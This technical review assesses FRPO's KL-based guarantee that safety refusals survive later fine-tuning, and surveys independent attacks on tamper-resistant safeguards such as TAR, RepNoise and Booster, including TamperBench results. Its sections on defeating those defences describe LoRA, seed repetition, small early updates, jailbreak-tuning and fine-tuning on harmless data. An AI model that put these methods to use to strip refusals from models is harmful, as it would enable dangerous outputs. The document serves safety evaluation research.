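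A better defence is that λ is a setting to tune. Sabbaghi and colleagues call it a "tunable hyperparameter", and there is nothing wrong with choosing it by experiment, as they did. The form of the objective then comes from the theory and the value of λ from the experiments. But the apparent agreement between theory and experiment is then no longer evidence that the theorem covers the distances in the experiments, and a developer with a different task would probably have to tune λ again.

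The units matter more for longer responses. Five nats is 0.25 nats per token for a 20-token response, which would put most of the reported range of 0.02 to 0.3 within the limit, but it is 0.1 for 50 tokens and only 0.025 for 200. The KL is an average over what Q writes, and detailed help with a harmful request is usually much longer than a refusal, which may take a sentence or two. The bound is therefore likely to be least informative for the policies that have lost the most reward.

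### Prompts and responses that training misses

The KL limit applies only to the 2,000 safety-training prompts, so Q could in principle respond exactly as π does on all of them, giving a measured KL of zero, and still comply with every other harmful request.

Real fine-tuning is unlikely to be so selective, since the same weights produce the responses to all prompts. Sabbaghi and colleagues also took their harmful prompts from three existing collections, WildJailbreak, Aegis 2.0 and RainbowTeaming, and results on a large sample should be close to results on other requests of the same kinds. But a sample can still miss rare kinds of request. If one request in a thousand is of some unusual type, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none.

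There is a similar gap in the responses. Long and colleagues warn that KL divergence and related measures give no guarantee about a distribution that can produce outcomes that P̂ gives zero probability. In their setting, P̂ contains only a limited number of past observations, so the guarantee leaves out many distributions. They prefer the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far outcomes have to move and so also covers outcomes missing from the data.

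A language model gives at least some probability to almost any response, so in theory FRPO avoids this problem. In training, though, FRPO works with eight sampled responses per prompt, and reweighting those eight cannot give any weight to other responses the model might have written.

The training settings indicate how much this leaves out. Sabbaghi and colleagues trained two open-weight models, Mistral and Qwen, for safety. For Mistral, they went through the 1,000 harmful prompts twice, sampling eight responses per prompt each time, for 16,000 in total. If each response had a 0.0001 probability of complying, the expected number of compliant responses would be 1.6, with a 20% chance of none. Qwen had three passes, so the expected number would be 2.4, with a 9% chance of none. In practice, the probability falls during training, so compliant responses are more common early on, but few are left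 to learn from once it is this low.

The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the distance. To ensure that every policy within 4 nats still refuses at least half the time, the model's probability of complying must be below about 1 in 12,000, which is just about detectable in 16,000 responses. For 10 nats, it must be below about 1 in 2 billion. No realistic amount of sampling would produce examples to train on at that rate, or let testers confirm that the rate was so low.

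This calculation assumes that a response either refuses or complies, but FRPO's reward is graded. For a harmful prompt, the reward is one minus the average of two harmfulness scores, one from OpenAI's moderation tool and one from the StrongREJECT judge. A refusal that includes a few useful details might get a reward of 0.7. At λ = 0.2, it would have about 4.5 times the weight of a clean refusal, so training pushes against it even if no response in the group complies fully.

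Partial lapses are probably much more common than full compliance, and training against them may also make full compliance rarer, because the same weights produce both. The algorithm also caps increases in a token's probability relative to the copy of the policy that wrote it, but not decreases. As Sabbaghi and colleagues note, this means the probability of bad tokens can fall towards zero. A few examples could therefore have a large effect. These are good reasons to think that FRPO can suppress responses it never samples, but they depend on how neural networks generalise, which the theorem does not cover.

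### Why a model might keep its refusals anyway

Sabbaghi and colleagues report that FRPO models keep more of their safety reward than GRPO models at distances where the theorem guarantees little or nothing. The theorem is consistent with this result but cannot explain it.

Part of the explanation may be that most of the KL divergence from ordinary fine-tuning comes from changes that have nothing to do with refusing. The KL divergence of a whole response is the sum of two parts, one from the change in how often the policy refuses and one from the change in what it writes when it refuses or complies. Suppose compliance rises from 0.01% to 1%, while the wording changes by 0.1 nats per token over 200 tokens. The change in wording accounts for 20 nats and the change in compliance for 0.036. The bound at λ = 0.2 is about −3 when computed from the total KL, which makes it useless. Computed from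 the 0.036 nats alone, it is 0.99, which matches the true reward to two decimal places.

The smaller figure is valid because the reward in this example depends only on whether the model complies. In general, the bound still holds when the KL divergence between the two policies' responses is replaced by the divergence between their reward distributions. But calculating that divergence requires measuring the rewards after fine-tuning, which would already show how much reward the model had kept, so the sharper bound can only help to explain a good result afterwards.

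It also suggests that attack-style fine-tuning is harder to withstand than ordinary fine-tuning at the same total KL. Training a model to comply is likely to put more of the divergence into compliance, which moves Q closer to the worst-case policy and its reward closer to the floor.

Both models go through the same fine-tuning, so the difference between FRPO and GRPO needs a further explanation. FRPO may make compliance with harmful requests much rarer even before fine-tuning, in ways that standard tests do not detect. Suppose that fine-tuning on GSM8K multiplies the odds of compliance by 100 for any model. A model that complied 1% of the time would then comply about half the time, while one that complied 0.01% of the time would comply about 1% of the time. Before fine-tuning, a test with 300 harmful requests would find about three compliant answers from the first model and probably none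 from the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Sabbaghi and colleagues found no difference between their FRPO and GRPO models in safety evaluations before fine-tuning, which fits this account but does not confirm it.

FRPO's large updates on prompts with one failure in eight could produce such a gap, with or without a guarantee about the neighbourhood. Researchers could check this by estimating how likely each base policy is to begin a compliant answer, which takes far fewer samples than waiting for a compliant answer to appear. They would also have to check that fine-tuning raises the odds of compliance by a similar factor in both models. If a new dataset or algorithm raised those odds much more in the FRPO model, that model's advantage could disappear even at a small KL distance.

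## Whether KL distance predicts what is lost

A KL radius describes what a model can withstand only if policies at the same distance from π lose similar amounts of reward. Suppose one developer fine-tunes π on GSM8K, another trains it by reinforcement learning on medical questions, and both resulting policies are 10 nats from π. If the first still refuses harmful requests and the second does not, knowing that a policy is 10 nats from π does little to help a developer predict whether it will refuse them.

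FRPO's floor is uninformative at most of the KL distances that fine-tuning covers, so KL matters there only as an empirical predictor of what is lost. If KL predicts this regardless of the fine-tuning method, Sabbaghi and colleagues' results should carry over to methods they did not try.

### KL on the new task

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, report that KL distance predicts what is lost in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model to pick up a can. For each task they trained many models by SFT and many by reinforcement learning, with different settings. The reinforcement learning rewarded success and had no penalty for moving away from the starting model. They then tested the language models on six unrelated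 benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, instruction following and coding.

The models trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their earlier abilities as they improved at the new task. The SFT models lost some of theirs, most sharply when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains came with large losses elsewhere. Shenfeld and colleagues repeated the SFT runs on chemistry with larger models, of 7 and 14 billion parameters, and found the same trade-off.

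To find out what determines how much a model forgets, the researchers used a network small enough to train hundreds of times. It learned to classify pictures of clothing and to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. For a picture of an even digit, any even digit counted as a correct answer. They then fine-tuned the network on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at classifying clothing. For each measure of change, they fitted a curve and calculated R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

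| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(π ‖ Q) on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL(Q ‖ π) on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation on the new task | 0.80 |
| Change in weights, weighted by their effect on the old task | 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations | 0.55 |

SFT and reinforcement learning fell on the same curve, so at a given KL the choice of method made little difference to forgetting. In another run, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which correct labels would move the network least in KL. A network trained by SFT on those labels forgot even less than the ones trained by reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning also matched that network's retention. Both results fit FRPO's assumption that the policy that fine-tuning reaches matters, rather than the method used.

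For the language models, KL distance explained 71% of the variance in what was lost (R² = 0.71). Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the rest to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy, which may be right. But the standard deviation around the fitted curve is still √0.29, or about 54%, of the standard deviation across all the runs. The fit is good enough to rank methods, but too loose to predict how much a particular model will lose at a particular distance.

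A second team found a weaker relation. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 between KL(π ‖ Q) and the drop on other tasks, across all its models, methods and datasets. A straight line would therefore explain about 27% of the variation, although Shenfeld's team fitted a curve. The KL estimates in *Retaining by Doing* used only 100 examples, so noise could account for part of the difference. Some later work assumes the relation. For example, *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) relies on it in a proof about forgetting, so the proof adds no evidence for it.

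There is also evidence from an intervention. Lou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, used GRPO to teach a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model 200 image classes in ten stages. Equally correct responses to the same image could differ greatly in KL from the previous stage's policy. In the later stages, when every response in a group was correct, rewarding only the responses with below-average KL reduced forgetting, while rewarding only those with above-average KL increased it. Ordinary GRPO gets no training signal from a group with equal rewards, so both versions added some, and the fairest comparison is between the two. Their KL is a per-token average in the direction KL(Q ‖ π), as in the FRPO experiments, but the task is very different from refusing harmful requests.

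### Why reinforcement learning stays close, and when that is bad news

Shenfeld and colleagues explain the advantage of reinforcement learning with a short calculation. Let S be the set of correct responses, and π(S) the probability that π gives one of them. For any policy Q that only gives correct responses,

KL(Q ‖ π) = KL( Q ‖ π(· | S) ) − ln π(S)

The second term does not depend on Q, so the closest such policy is π(· | S), which is π with its wrong answers removed. Reinforcement learning samples from the model and reinforces what succeeds, so it tends towards this policy. A model that is right half the time can become right every time by moving a KL distance of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, per response. SFT moves the model towards someone else's answers, which may be much farther away. The proof that policy-gradient training reaches the closest solution needs assumptions that neural networks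 do not strictly satisfy, a limitation stated in the paper.

This is reassuring if the unanticipated procedure is reinforcement learning for a harmless purpose, but worrying if it is attack-style fine-tuning. If the fine-tuning reward favours compliance with harmful requests, S is the set of compliant responses, and the same formula gives the always-compliant policy that is closest in KL to the starting one. Nearly all the KL from such training would come from removing refusals, so the model could lose far more of its original reward per nat than the curves for chemistry or mathematics predict.

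None of the six benchmarks measures refusals, which a model can lose much faster than it loses knowledge, as in the experiments by Guo and colleagues. An adapted policy has only one KL on the new task, and that number cannot by itself predict both losses. At best, each behaviour has its own curve relating KL to how much is lost, and the curve for refusals may not resemble the one for general knowledge.

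Agent training provides a milder example. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TSRL*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on simulated household chores and then on online shopping, or in the opposite order. SFT on shopping cut success at the chores from 74.4% to 69.3%, while SFT on the chores cut success at shopping from 64.3% to 29.4%. With GRPO as the second stage, success was 74.2% at the chores and 65.0% at shopping, so reinforcement learning kept both skills. The size of the SFT loss depended heavily on which skill came first.

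### KL on the old task

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* that KL should be measured on prompts from the earlier task. If the model's responses to those prompts do not change, their average reward cannot change either, however much the model has changed elsewhere. KL measured on the new task is a reasonable substitute only when the two sets of prompts are similar enough.

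They turn this into a bound. With rewards between 0 and 1, the change in average reward cannot exceed the total variation between the two policies' responses. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits total variation to the square root of half the KL. So on the old prompts

| E_{y∼π}[r] − E_{y∼Q}[r] |  ≤  √( KL(π ‖ Q) / 2 )  =  √( H · k / 2 )

where k is the per-token KL and H the length of the response. Total variation is the same in both directions, so the bound also holds with KL(Q ‖ π).

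In principle, the bound determines which prompts matter, but it is very loose. It reaches 1, the largest possible loss, at 2 nats per response. For a 200-token response that is 0.01 nats per token, which nearly all the FRPO fine-tuning runs exceed. The bound also depends only on KL, so at a given KL it is the same for an FRPO policy and a GRPO policy. FRPO's floor does at least depend on how often the base policy already misbehaves.

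Luo's team trained Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, on five tasks in sequence: medical questions, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. They chose recent datasets so that the model was less likely to have seen similar material. Training with plain GRPO caused forgetting. In the 2-billion-parameter model, navigation accuracy fell from 54.8% just after training on that task to 17.1% at the end of the sequence. So reinforcement learning does not always preserve earlier skills as well as it did in Shenfeld's experiments.

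Luo and colleagues also added GRPO's usual penalty, which limits KL on the current task, and concluded that it does not reduce forgetting. Their mean accuracies over the five tasks, shown in the table, do not clearly support that conclusion.

| Model and method | Just after learning each task | At the end | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, no KL penalty | 55.9% | 44.3% | 11.6 points |
| 2B, with KL penalty | 48.8% | 42.3% | 6.5 points |
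| 4B, no KL penalty | 59.3% | 48.5% | 10.9 points |
| 4B, with KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% | 6.5 points |

With the penalty, both models forgot less. The 2B model also learned much less, and so ended up slightly worse overall, while the 4B model ended up better. Learning less leaves less to forget, which may explain part of the 2B model's smaller drop but hardly explains the 4B model's, since that model learned nearly the same amount with and without the penalty. These results suggest that limiting KL on the current task can reduce learning and only partly prevents forgetting, but they don't show that KL on the current task is uninformative. Luo's team also says that Shenfeld's team partly credits GRPO's KL penalty for its retention, although Shenfeld's team trained without one.

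The paper's own method, CPO, penalises changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks. On the 4B model, its average accuracy fell from 69.7% to 67.3%, while that of GSPO, a variant of GRPO that learned the tasks equally well, fell from 70.1% to 55.9%. CPO also had a much lower KL on the earlier tasks. This fits the argument, but comparing two methods cannot show how closely the loss follows KL.

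Shenfeld's toy experiments don't settle the choice between the two sets of prompts either, because they don't test KL on the old task as a predictor. The closest predictor they test is the weighted change in weights, which approximates KL on the old task when the changes are small. Fu and colleagues use a similar approximation in their theory of forgetting. The weighted change reached an R² of only 0.58, but the weight changes may have been too large for the approximation to hold, so the exact KL could still have predicted forgetting well.

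Shenfeld's team prefers to measure KL on the new task because nobody can list all of a language model's earlier abilities and measure KL on each. This objection is much weaker for refusals, since the developers know which behaviour they want to keep and have collections of harmful requests on which to measure KL.

### More movement with better retention

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, report a case where KL distance wrongly predicts which of two models forgets more. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions by SFT, then trained the result further by reinforcement learning. The final model retained more of the original model's abilities than the SFT model did, although its KL distance from the original was larger. They define this KL on the retention benchmarks, in the direction KL(π ‖ Q), so measuring on old prompts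 does not remove the discrepancy.

Their explanation concerns attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. They swapped head activations between pairs of prompts and identified 297 heads in the original model that mattered for answering. About 68% of these still mattered in the model trained by reinforcement learning, and 52% in the SFT model. They suggest that reinforcement learning changed what the model writes while leaving more of its computation in place than SFT did.

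The evidence for that mechanism is thin. It comes from one model and one new task. The prompts used to find the heads were chemistry questions, so those heads may not be the ones that support the earlier abilities. The comparison is also between an SFT model and the same model after more training, so the second stage may have repaired damage from the first while adding other changes.

The reversal is plausible even without a theory of attention heads. A bound limits the loss at a given KL, but the actual loss can be smaller, and a change of wording can add many nats of KL without changing the reward. Given the scatter in Shenfeld's language-model results, ranking by KL would put some pairs of models in the wrong order anyway. So this result is a good reason not to treat KL as an exact measure of damage, but it only weakly supports discarding KL.

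### Where in the response the change falls

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) measured KL token by token and found that safety training had mostly changed the first few tokens of a response. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses to a set of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they made the version without safety training begin with a refusal phrase, its rate of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase.

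Fine-tuning on harmful examples reversed the change at the same tokens. After six updates, the attack success rate had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the KL from the original chat model was much larger at the first few tokens than at later ones. Qi and colleagues measured this KL on harmful prompts, using responses from the fine-tuned model, so it has the same direction as the KL in FRPO's constraint.

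Those models are from 2023 and early 2024, and later work shows that the pattern depends on the training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how strongly training suppresses each token of an unsafe response, comparing standard DPO with a version that presents the training examples in stages. Between tokens 20 and 100, average suppression across three models was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged version. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that a model's internal signs of recognising harm grow clearer as a harmful response gets longer, although they appear mainly when the researchers insert the special tokens that normally open the assistant's turn. A model can therefore still recognise harm when its next-token probabilities no longer reflect it.

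Where the early tokens decide the outcome, a per-token average can rank two policies in the wrong order. Suppose fine-tuning A changes the wording by 0.05 nats at every token of a 200-token response and leaves refusals intact. Fine-tuning B turns a policy that complied 1% of the time into one that always complies. This adds 4.6 nats within the first five tokens, and B changes each later token by only 0.01 nats. B then averages about 0.03 nats per token, less than A, even though only B removes the refusals.

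| | First 5 tokens | Other 195 tokens | Whole response | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, still refuses | 0.25 nats | 9.75 nats | 10.0 nats | 0.050 nats |
| B, always complies | 4.6 nats | 1.95 nats | 6.55 nats | 0.033 nats |

B looks like the safer policy by either of the last two columns, but its average over the first five tokens alone is 0.92 nats, about 18 times A's. Longer answers dilute the average further. If B writes 1,000 tokens of detailed help, its average falls to about 0.015 nats, though B is no safer.

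Measuring KL only over the opening tokens would also miss some changes, since a policy could begin with a refusal and then help anyway. Reporting KL by token position, alongside the total, would show changes both in the opening and later in the response.

### What to measure for FRPO

FRPO's constraint averages KL over the safety-training prompts, which is consistent with Luo's argument on this point. KL on GSM8K problems may help predict how much a run will damage refusals, but the theorem does not use it. A test of FRPO would be most informative if it measured KL on harmful requests that neither training stage used, and reported it separately from KL on harmless requests and on the new task. Averaging all three together could hide the only change that matters, as could leaving out some kinds of harmful request.

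The direction of the KL divergence makes little difference in the toy network, where the two directions gave R² values of 0.96 and 0.93, but it can make a large difference for rare behaviour. For example, suppose policy C complies with a harmful request 1% of the time and policy D 0.01% of the time, and fine-tuning raises both rates to 50%.

| Base policy | KL(Q ‖ π) | KL(π ‖ Q) |
|---|---|---|
| C, complies 1 in 100 | 1.6 nats | 0.64 nats |
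| D, complies 1 in 10,000 | 3.9 nats | 0.69 nats |

KL(π ‖ Q) depends mostly on how many refusals fine-tuning has removed. KL(Q ‖ π), which FRPO limits, also depends on how rare compliance was before fine-tuning. If FRPO makes compliance rarer than GRPO does, its policy will show a larger KL(Q ‖ π) after losing the same number of refusals. On a graph of reward against KL(Q ‖ π), that looks like greater robustness, and by the theorem's definition it is. But it helps a developer only if the same fine-tuning takes longer to reach the larger KL. Researchers therefore need to report reward after identical fine-tuning as well as at equal KL.

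KL(Q ‖ π) is still the right direction for checking whether a policy lies inside the neighbourhood, but it requires sampling new responses from every adapted policy Q. KL(π ‖ Q) takes less compute, because researchers can sample responses from π once and score them under each Q. Nearly all of those responses will be refusals, so KL(π ‖ Q) shows how much less likely they are under Q but little about what Q generates instead.

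Current evidence suggests that KL is a reasonable way to compare similar runs of ordinary fine-tuning. It is much less reliable across different kinds of adaptation, and the evidence is weakest for attack-style fine-tuning. An FRPO model that kept its refusals after GSM8K training moved it 0.1 nats per token might still lose them after an attack moved it the same distance.

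## Independent tests of other safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

Sabbaghi and colleagues did not test FRPO against attack-style fine-tuning. Other teams have built safeguards to resist it, and independent researchers have since attacked them. Many of these safeguards did well in their designers' own tests but much worse when someone else chose the fine-tuning. Once an FRPO model is released, other people would choose its fine-tuning too.

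### Training against simulated attacks

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) is one of the best known of these safeguards. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) assumes that an attacker has the weights and can fine-tune them in any way, but only for a limited number of steps (adjustments of the weights), such as 500.

TAR starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard and then repeats a loop. The developers fine-tune a copy of the model for 64 steps, as an attacker might, and measure how unsafe the copy has become. They then adjust the original so that the same attack would do less damage. Over many rounds this minimises

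a · E_attack[ L_safety(attack(θ)) ] + b · L_retain(θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, and attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack. L_safety is high when the attacked copy is unsafe, L_retain is high when the original model has lost general ability, and a and b set how much each term counts.

Tamirisa and colleagues treat the attack as a fixed shift in the weights. They find the change that would make the attacked copy safer and apply it to the original. An exact update would take a lot of computation, because it would have to trace how all 64 steps of the attack depend on the starting weights. The approximation ignores that changing the starting weights would also change the shift the attack produces.

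The choice of L_safety made a large difference. Models trained with the obvious choice, maximizing the attacker's training loss, learned to make that loss explode in the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker quickly recovered. For dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues had more success making the attacked copy's predictions as uncertain as possible, which eventually held the simulated attacker back over all 64 steps.

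FRPO does not simulate fine-tuning, because the formula for Q* gives the worst case directly. TAR averages over the simulated attacks that its developers thought to include. TAR's advantage is that these attacks can bring out responses the original model would almost never write, because the fine-tuning data supply them, whereas FRPO can only reweight the eight responses it has sampled.

TAR tries to make harmful fine-tuning fail, so a better training technique could defeat it completely. FRPO's guarantee covers policies within a certain radius of the FRPO-trained model, so a better technique can get around it only by moving the model beyond that radius.

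### What TAR claimed and what a second team found

An early version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning and reported tests with 28 attacks. A later version claims resistance to hundreds of steps and reports tests with up to 26 attacks. In the main experiments, Tamirisa and colleagues tried to remove dangerous knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and keep it from returning. They measured that knowledge with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores 25%.

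| Subject | No defence | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks | Best rival after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% |

The figures after attacks are averages over all the attacks. Even by its designers' account, TAR caused a large drop in accuracy on other subjects, averaging 10.6 points.

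The results for refusals, which are closer to FRPO's aim, were much weaker. Averaged across five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% against the ordinary model. TAR also cut the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, from 8.1 to 6.3. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR was less reliable against LoRA-style fine-tuning and against some learning rates outside the range used in training. They attribute this to the choice of simulated attacks and expect that adding the missing attacks would fix the problem.

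Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-examined TAR's protection of biosecurity knowledge. They first reran three of the original attacks on the released model, using the original code and changing only the random seed, which controls chance elements of training. Tamirisa's team had reported that two of these attacks left accuracy near chance and that the third raised it to about 45%. Qi's team ran each attack five times. Some runs gave similar results, but the best run of every attack passed 60%, which matters because an attacker can repeat a run and keep the best result.

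Other small changes made the attacks more dependable, such as replacing TAR's custom training code with a widely used library and changing the learning rate schedule. Qi and colleagues also confirmed that LoRA largely defeated TAR.

Qi's team traced part of TAR's effect to the start of fine-tuning, when the gradients became extremely large and the loss jumped. They suspect that the resulting updates damaged the model, including the ability the attack was trying to recover. When they kept the early updates small, the jump largely disappeared and the attack succeeded consistently. Tamirisa's team had chosen TAR's loss function partly to avoid a defence that works only in the first few steps, but if Qi's team is right, TAR still depended on those steps.

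In the result most relevant to unanticipated fine-tuning, Qi's team fine-tuned the TAR model only on text that its developers had chosen as knowledge to keep, and this also restored much of the biosecurity accuracy. They found a similar weakness in RepNoise, a 2024 defence that pushes a model's internal states on harmful questions towards random noise. Its designers reported that a model with this defence still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi's team instead used 100 harmless examples, which earlier researchers had picked out of Alpaca as likely to weaken safety training, and the model largely regained its ability to answer harmful questions. So a defence built for harmful data can fail on harmless data, even though harmless data looks like the easier case.

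Averaging results across attacks had hidden some of TAR's weakness. Only two of the 28 original attacks used LoRA, and 20 were variants of the same fine-tuning on one dataset. If 26 attacks leave accuracy at 25% and two restore it to 65%, the average is below 28%. An attacker will use whichever attack works rather than pick one of the 28 at random, so the average understates the risk.

Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, since they concern small models from 2023 and 2024 and Qi's team examined only two defences. But the gap between designers' claims and outside tests persisted. According to a review cited by Hossain and colleagues, designers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers found that the best defences lasted several hundred.

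### TamperBench

The broadest current evidence comes from TamperBench, which Hossain and colleagues presented at KDD, a data-mining conference, in August 2026. They tested 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of tampering. Two fine-tune the model on harmless data, one changing all the weights and the other using LoRA. Six fine-tune it on harmful data, and these include fine-tuning in other languages and "jailbreak-tuning", which trains a model to be susceptible to a specific kind of jailbreak. The last disturbs the model's internal states as it runs, without changing the weights.

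For each pairing of model and attack, Hossain and colleagues searched over 40 combinations of settings. Among those that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by no more than 10%, they kept the one with the highest StrongREJECT score. The limit is relative, so a model that began at 0.45 had to keep at least 0.405. Without this limit, the search could choose models too damaged to be dangerous. In one such case, full fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 59% to 18%.

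Every model had a worst-case StrongREJECT score above 0.74. Among undefended models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the worst cases ranged from 0.86 to 0.90. One form of jailbreak-tuning was the most damaging attack on 14 of the 21 models, with an average score of 0.84, but plain fine-tuning on harmful data was almost as effective, averaging 0.82 when it updated all the weights and 0.81 with LoRA. Larger models did not seem more resistant. In a smaller set of trials, harmful LoRA fine-tuning brought Qwen3-32B to 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93.

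Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had released with a defence built in. One of them, CRL, uses contrastive learning to separate the model's internal states for harmful and harmless text. It helped against harmless fine-tuning, where the average score was 0.26 compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. It made almost no difference against malicious attacks, where both models averaged 0.85 and the worst cases were 0.87 with CRL and 0.88 without.

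TAR lowered the worst case by 0.12, more than CRL did. But before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, while the CRL model and the undefended model both scored about 0.45. Some of this gap came from answers in the wrong format, but when Hossain and colleagues used a language model to grade the answers regardless of format, the score rose only to 0.24. The TAR model may therefore appear safer partly because it is less capable.

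The 10% limit is also rough. Hossain and colleagues measured MMLU-Pro on 560 questions, where a score of 0.45 has a standard error of about 0.02, and the permitted loss of 0.045 is only about twice that. For the TAR model, the permitted loss is 0.018 and the standard error is 0.016, so it is hard to tell whether an attacked model stayed within the limit. This has little effect on the overall finding, because scores above 0.8 were common and a badly damaged model could not reach them.

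Hossain and colleagues also implemented seven defences and applied each to three models, using the settings the original papers recommended. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, four of the seven (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD) left the average StrongREJECT score under malicious attack within 0.04 of the undefended model's. TAR reduced the score from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 0.07 and 0.09, yet the attacked models still averaged at least 0.70 on StrongREJECT.

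The settings may have caused some of these failures. Ordinary fine-tuning on CTRL's data mixture lowered MMLU-Pro scores as much as CTRL did, which suggests that the data or the training settings caused the loss, rather than CTRL's own technique. Several defences were also designed for weaker attacks than TamperBench's, so Hossain and colleagues tried tuning two of the defences to a weaker attack.

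### Defences tuned to a weaker attack

Of the experiments in TamperBench, this one comes closest to testing transfer directly. The weakened attack was harmful LoRA fine-tuning limited to 64 steps, with only 2% harmful examples in the data. For each of three models, Hossain and colleagues first searched for the version of this attack that most damaged the undefended model, then for the defence settings that best resisted it. Finally, they ran new 40-trial searches for both the weakened and full-strength attacks against the model defended with those settings.

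The two defences were Booster, which trains a model to reduce the effect of harmful updates, and TAR-V, another team's implementation of TAR. The table gives the three improvements that Hossain and colleagues highlight from the six combinations of defence and model.

| Defence and model | Weakened attack, before tuning | Weakened attack, after tuning | Strong attack, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
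| Booster, Qwen3-8B | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.82 or more |
| Booster, Llama-3-8B | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.82 or more |
| TAR-V, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.82 or more |

Tuning did not achieve this by making the models less capable. In five of the six combinations, the tuned defence lowered the MMLU-Pro score less than the default one did. With Booster on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, the drop shrank from 0.14 to 0.08.

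Booster's result on Qwen3-8B is impressive but limited. The developers had tuned the defence against one fixed version of the weakened attack, and a new search over other versions still reached only 0.07. The protection therefore carried over to settings not used in the tuning, as long as the attack was short and used mostly harmless data. It did not carry over to the strong attack, which was also LoRA fine-tuning and differed mainly in using more steps and more harmful data. Testing only the weakened attack would have made the problem look nearly solved.

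Hossain and colleagues did not report KL distances, so two explanations remain possible. The strong attack may have moved the model farther, beyond a neighbourhood that Booster protects. Or the two attacks may have moved the model similar distances but changed different things, since a larger share of harmful examples puts more of the change into refusals. The first explanation would fit FRPO's picture of a protected radius. The second would count against using any single distance to describe what a defence can withstand.

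### Inside or outside FRPO's radius

TamperBench did not test FRPO, so these scores do not apply to it directly. But an attacked model that answers harmful requests and keeps at least 90% of its MMLU-Pro score must lie either inside or outside the neighbourhood that FRPO is meant to protect, and either case is a problem for the claim that FRPO's protection extends to unanticipated fine-tuning.

If the attack stays within FRPO's constraint, the FRPO model has to withstand it, because the constraint makes no exception for malicious intent. For a 200-token response, the guarantee for λ = 0.2 covers only one-twelfth of the distance to the practical limit of 0.3 nats per token. Beyond that, only experiments could show whether the model withstands the attack.

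Capable policies that have lost their refusals exist within the practical limit. One such policy responds exactly as π does to harmless prompts, so it keeps π's general abilities, but on harmful prompts it gives only the compliant responses that π occasionally gives. If π complied once in 10,000 attempts, this policy is 9.2 nats away from π on harmful prompts, or about 0.018 nats per token over a 500-token answer. Real fine-tuning may not reach that exact policy, but the TamperBench results show that it can reach policies that behave much like it.

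If the attacked model lies outside the limit of 0.3 nats per token, FRPO's guarantee doesn't cover it, and Sabbaghi and colleagues' reason for stopping there, that policies beyond it are useless, would not hold for attacks. They saw helpfulness collapse in fine-tuning runs on Alpaca and GSM8K, where the largest distances came from overfitting. An attacker who tries 40 settings and discards the damaged models keeps only those that avoided this collapse. The two teams use different measures, and a model could keep its score on multiple-choice questions while becoming a worse assistant. But the high StrongREJECT scores show that the attacked models could still write useful answers.

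The dilemma doesn't show that FRPO would fail. An FRPO model might resist every attack that ends inside the radius, and most attacks might end there. But if an attack inside the radius succeeds, we can't explain the failure by saying the model moved too far. We also can't dismiss a successful attack outside the radius by saying it made the model useless if the model still works.

### Ordinary fine-tuning and a different mechanism

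FRPO's defenders can reply that it was never meant to stop attackers. Sabbaghi and colleagues aim it at later "ordinary" fine-tuning, and a method that protects only against that can still be worth having. Qi and colleagues defend such limited claims in general by comparing them to safe ratings. One rating certifies only that an expert with common burglary tools would need more than 15 minutes to break in, which is useful to a buyer who knows what it covers. Qi and colleagues likewise count protection against harmless fine-tuning as progress, provided that the designers state the limit.

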